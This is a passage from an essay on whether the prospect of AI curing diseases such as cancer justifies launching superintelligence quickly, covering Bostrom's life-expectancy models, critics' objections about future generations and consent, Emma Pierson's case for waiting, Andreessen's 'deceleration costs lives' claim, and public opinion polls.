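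He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans. Younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. On this measure too, most older people are worse off than the young, which favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many infants die, he isn't sure whether older people are worse off.

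The "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, justifies far less risk. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and AGI would secure the other three. If only those years count, this person should accept a catastrophe probability of at most 1 − 37/40, or 7.5%. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the limit, but only an enormous improvement would bring it near 97%.

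Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and failing health. If medicine restored an 80-year-old's youth, the years after 80 could be as good as any others. He cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who make decisions for such patients underestimated how much they wanted to live.

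The study is good evidence against dismissing the interests of old people. But the patients were deciding about their own time, so their answers don't show how much danger they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer themselves.

### What the models leave out

Bostrom's average treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. One critic argues that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer the certain deaths, because the survivors could have descendants. Almost everyone would call a plan to kill 97% of humanity an atrocity, so the critic thinks that a 97% chance of killing everyone must be at least as bad.

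Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the expected results were the same.

The critic replied that the later models can still allow very large risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%, or 2.6 billion expected deaths. Bostrom is right that there can be a moral difference between killing people and letting something happen, but anyone who relies on that difference should also apply it to people who delay AI and let others die of disease.

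Other critics say the models leave out much of what living people want. Parents want their children to have good lives. Many people want humanity to continue after them, or want to live in a world they can understand, and some have religious or other objections to living for centuries.

Bostrom expects wishes within families roughly to cancel out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. He compares the person-affecting view to one faction in a "moral parliament", alongside other views. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. His critics point to climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste for centuries, which suggest that the future counts for something, even if for less than the present.

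Even a modest concern for later generations can greatly delay the best launch date. One critic supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit those generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, life expectancy with the best launch date is about 774 years. Accepting 696 years instead would move the launch from about 9 years away to about 22 and cut the risk from 32% to 16%.

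### Who has agreed to the operation?

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone whether to take the risk.

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches such an AI. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, let alone a 20% or 95% risk. Supporters of a quick launch could say that the average person is confused about what is good for them. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and he doesn't want paternalism that takes a 95% risk of killing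 everyone to give people very long lives.

Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people. He is right that the lack of consent is a serious gap in the argument for a quick launch. But a delay would also affect people who haven't agreed to it, such as a cancer patient who would gladly take the risk. Even a majority vote would bind some people to a choice they opposed. The case for requiring consent is stronger for a launch than for a delay, because a failed launch couldn't be undone, whereas voters could end a delay if they changed their minds.

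### Two kinds of patient

Emma Pierson, the Berkeley professor who would rather wait for a cure, has more at stake than most. She is 35, and her mother, who has the same mutation, had breast cancer at 45. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier to lower her risk. The surgery brought on menopause at once and ended her chance of bearing children naturally. Yet she found herself hoping that GPT-6 would disappoint.

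Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, because the data are limited and trials take time. She also thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. She would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but she worries about everything else it would do. She gives the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as an example.

Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make bioweapons, so it first stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions. According to The Atlantic, this made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. After the US government banned foreign users, Anthropic shut the model down. Pierson doesn't say whether Anthropic or the government overreacted, but she takes the episode as a sign that institutions aren't ready for such rapid releases. AI Brief's *AI professor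 argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) adds that she wants society to have more time to deal with inequality, surveillance, war and the loss of work and meaning.

Her choice shows that someone with a strong personal interest in a cure can still prefer to wait. But she doesn't expect a quick cure, so she thinks she is giving up less by waiting than a patient who believes in Amodei's compressed century would. She also isn't dying, and she can't make the choice for people who are.

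Patients have sometimes campaigned hard for faster access to experimental drugs. In October 1988, AIDS activists from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand it. Many expected to die before the usual trials finished. Their campaign helped change how the agency treats drugs for deadly diseases, and it is a good precedent for the trial reforms that both routes need. It is a weaker precedent for hurrying towards AGI, because a patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks their own life, while AGI would also endanger people who aren't ill.

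### Does slowing AI kill people?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He then called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if someone had stopped that AI from existing. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* treats the first claim as the extreme form of the belief that the greatest danger is moving too slowly.

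Supporters of faster AI often speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom a delayed technology would have saved. They argue that if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, explains this argument in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, but questions whether AI can cure the disease.

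His question matters because a delay causes deaths only if the AI would have prevented them. Andreessen also overstates his claim by using the word "any". Under the earlier rule, a delay that made AI sufficiently safer would save more lives than it lost, even if AGI could prevent nearly all deaths.

Calling the delay murder also blurs the distinction most people draw between causing a death and failing to prevent one. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, she doesn't harm the patients it would have saved in the same way, and few people would blame her for their deaths.

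A law that slows AI falls somewhere between these cases. Supporters of faster AI compare it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The comparison is partly fair, because a government that stops a company's research is doing more than declining to help. But the surgeon endangers nobody except the patient. A closer comparison is a police officer who stops an ambulance from driving along a crowded pavement. The officer hasn't committed murder, even if the delay kills the patient and the officer misjudged the danger.

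The distinction also affects whether to delay ten years to lower the risk by one percentage point. Delaying would mean failing to prevent up to 620 million deaths, while the extra risk from launching without the delay would cause 82 million in expectation. Someone who thinks causing a death is eight times as bad as failing to prevent one should choose the delay, even on the person-affecting view. Many people would find a factor of eight too high when so many lives are at stake, and an accidental catastrophe isn't as bad as deliberate killing. But medical regulators already accept something similar when they hold back a promising drug for testing, knowing that some patients will die before it is approved.

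### What do people say they want?

Opinion polls are the closest thing to a vote on these issues, and most of the detailed ones come from the United States. Conti (2026) writes in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that American attitudes to AI mostly range "from ambivalence to horror". But people's answers depend a lot on which kind of AI the question is about.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

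People may be friendlier to AI that helps to make medicines than to AI in the doctor's office. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, surveyed 5,023 American adults, and about two-thirds wanted AI to play at least a small part in developing new medicines. But when Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Opinions may have changed as people have got used to chatbots. By 2024 about one in six American adults was asking one for health advice at least once a month, according to a survey by the health policy organisation KFF cited in AACR's *Cancer Today’s Spring 2026 Issue* (2026).

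These results fit the dedicated route better than the general one, but none of the questions asked people to choose between them. People can easily agree that AI should be proven safe first when the question doesn't include a drawback. A fairer question would specify how many years a delay might add to the wait for cures and how much it might lower the risk of extinction. Even then, people who have never thought about a one-point change in that risk might answer very differently if the wording changed slightly.

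A cure might not change many minds about AI either. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that people fear losing their purpose and control over their own lives, which better medicine wouldn't restore. She mentions a poll in which Americans appeared more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants.

Americans are also a small minority of the people whom AGI would put at risk. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, and in Indonesia 80%, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos asked about existing products, not superintelligence, and its respondents in China and Indonesia were more urban and educated than the general population. But the gap is wide enough that the worldwide majority Haggstrom wants to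 consult might disagree with the American majority.
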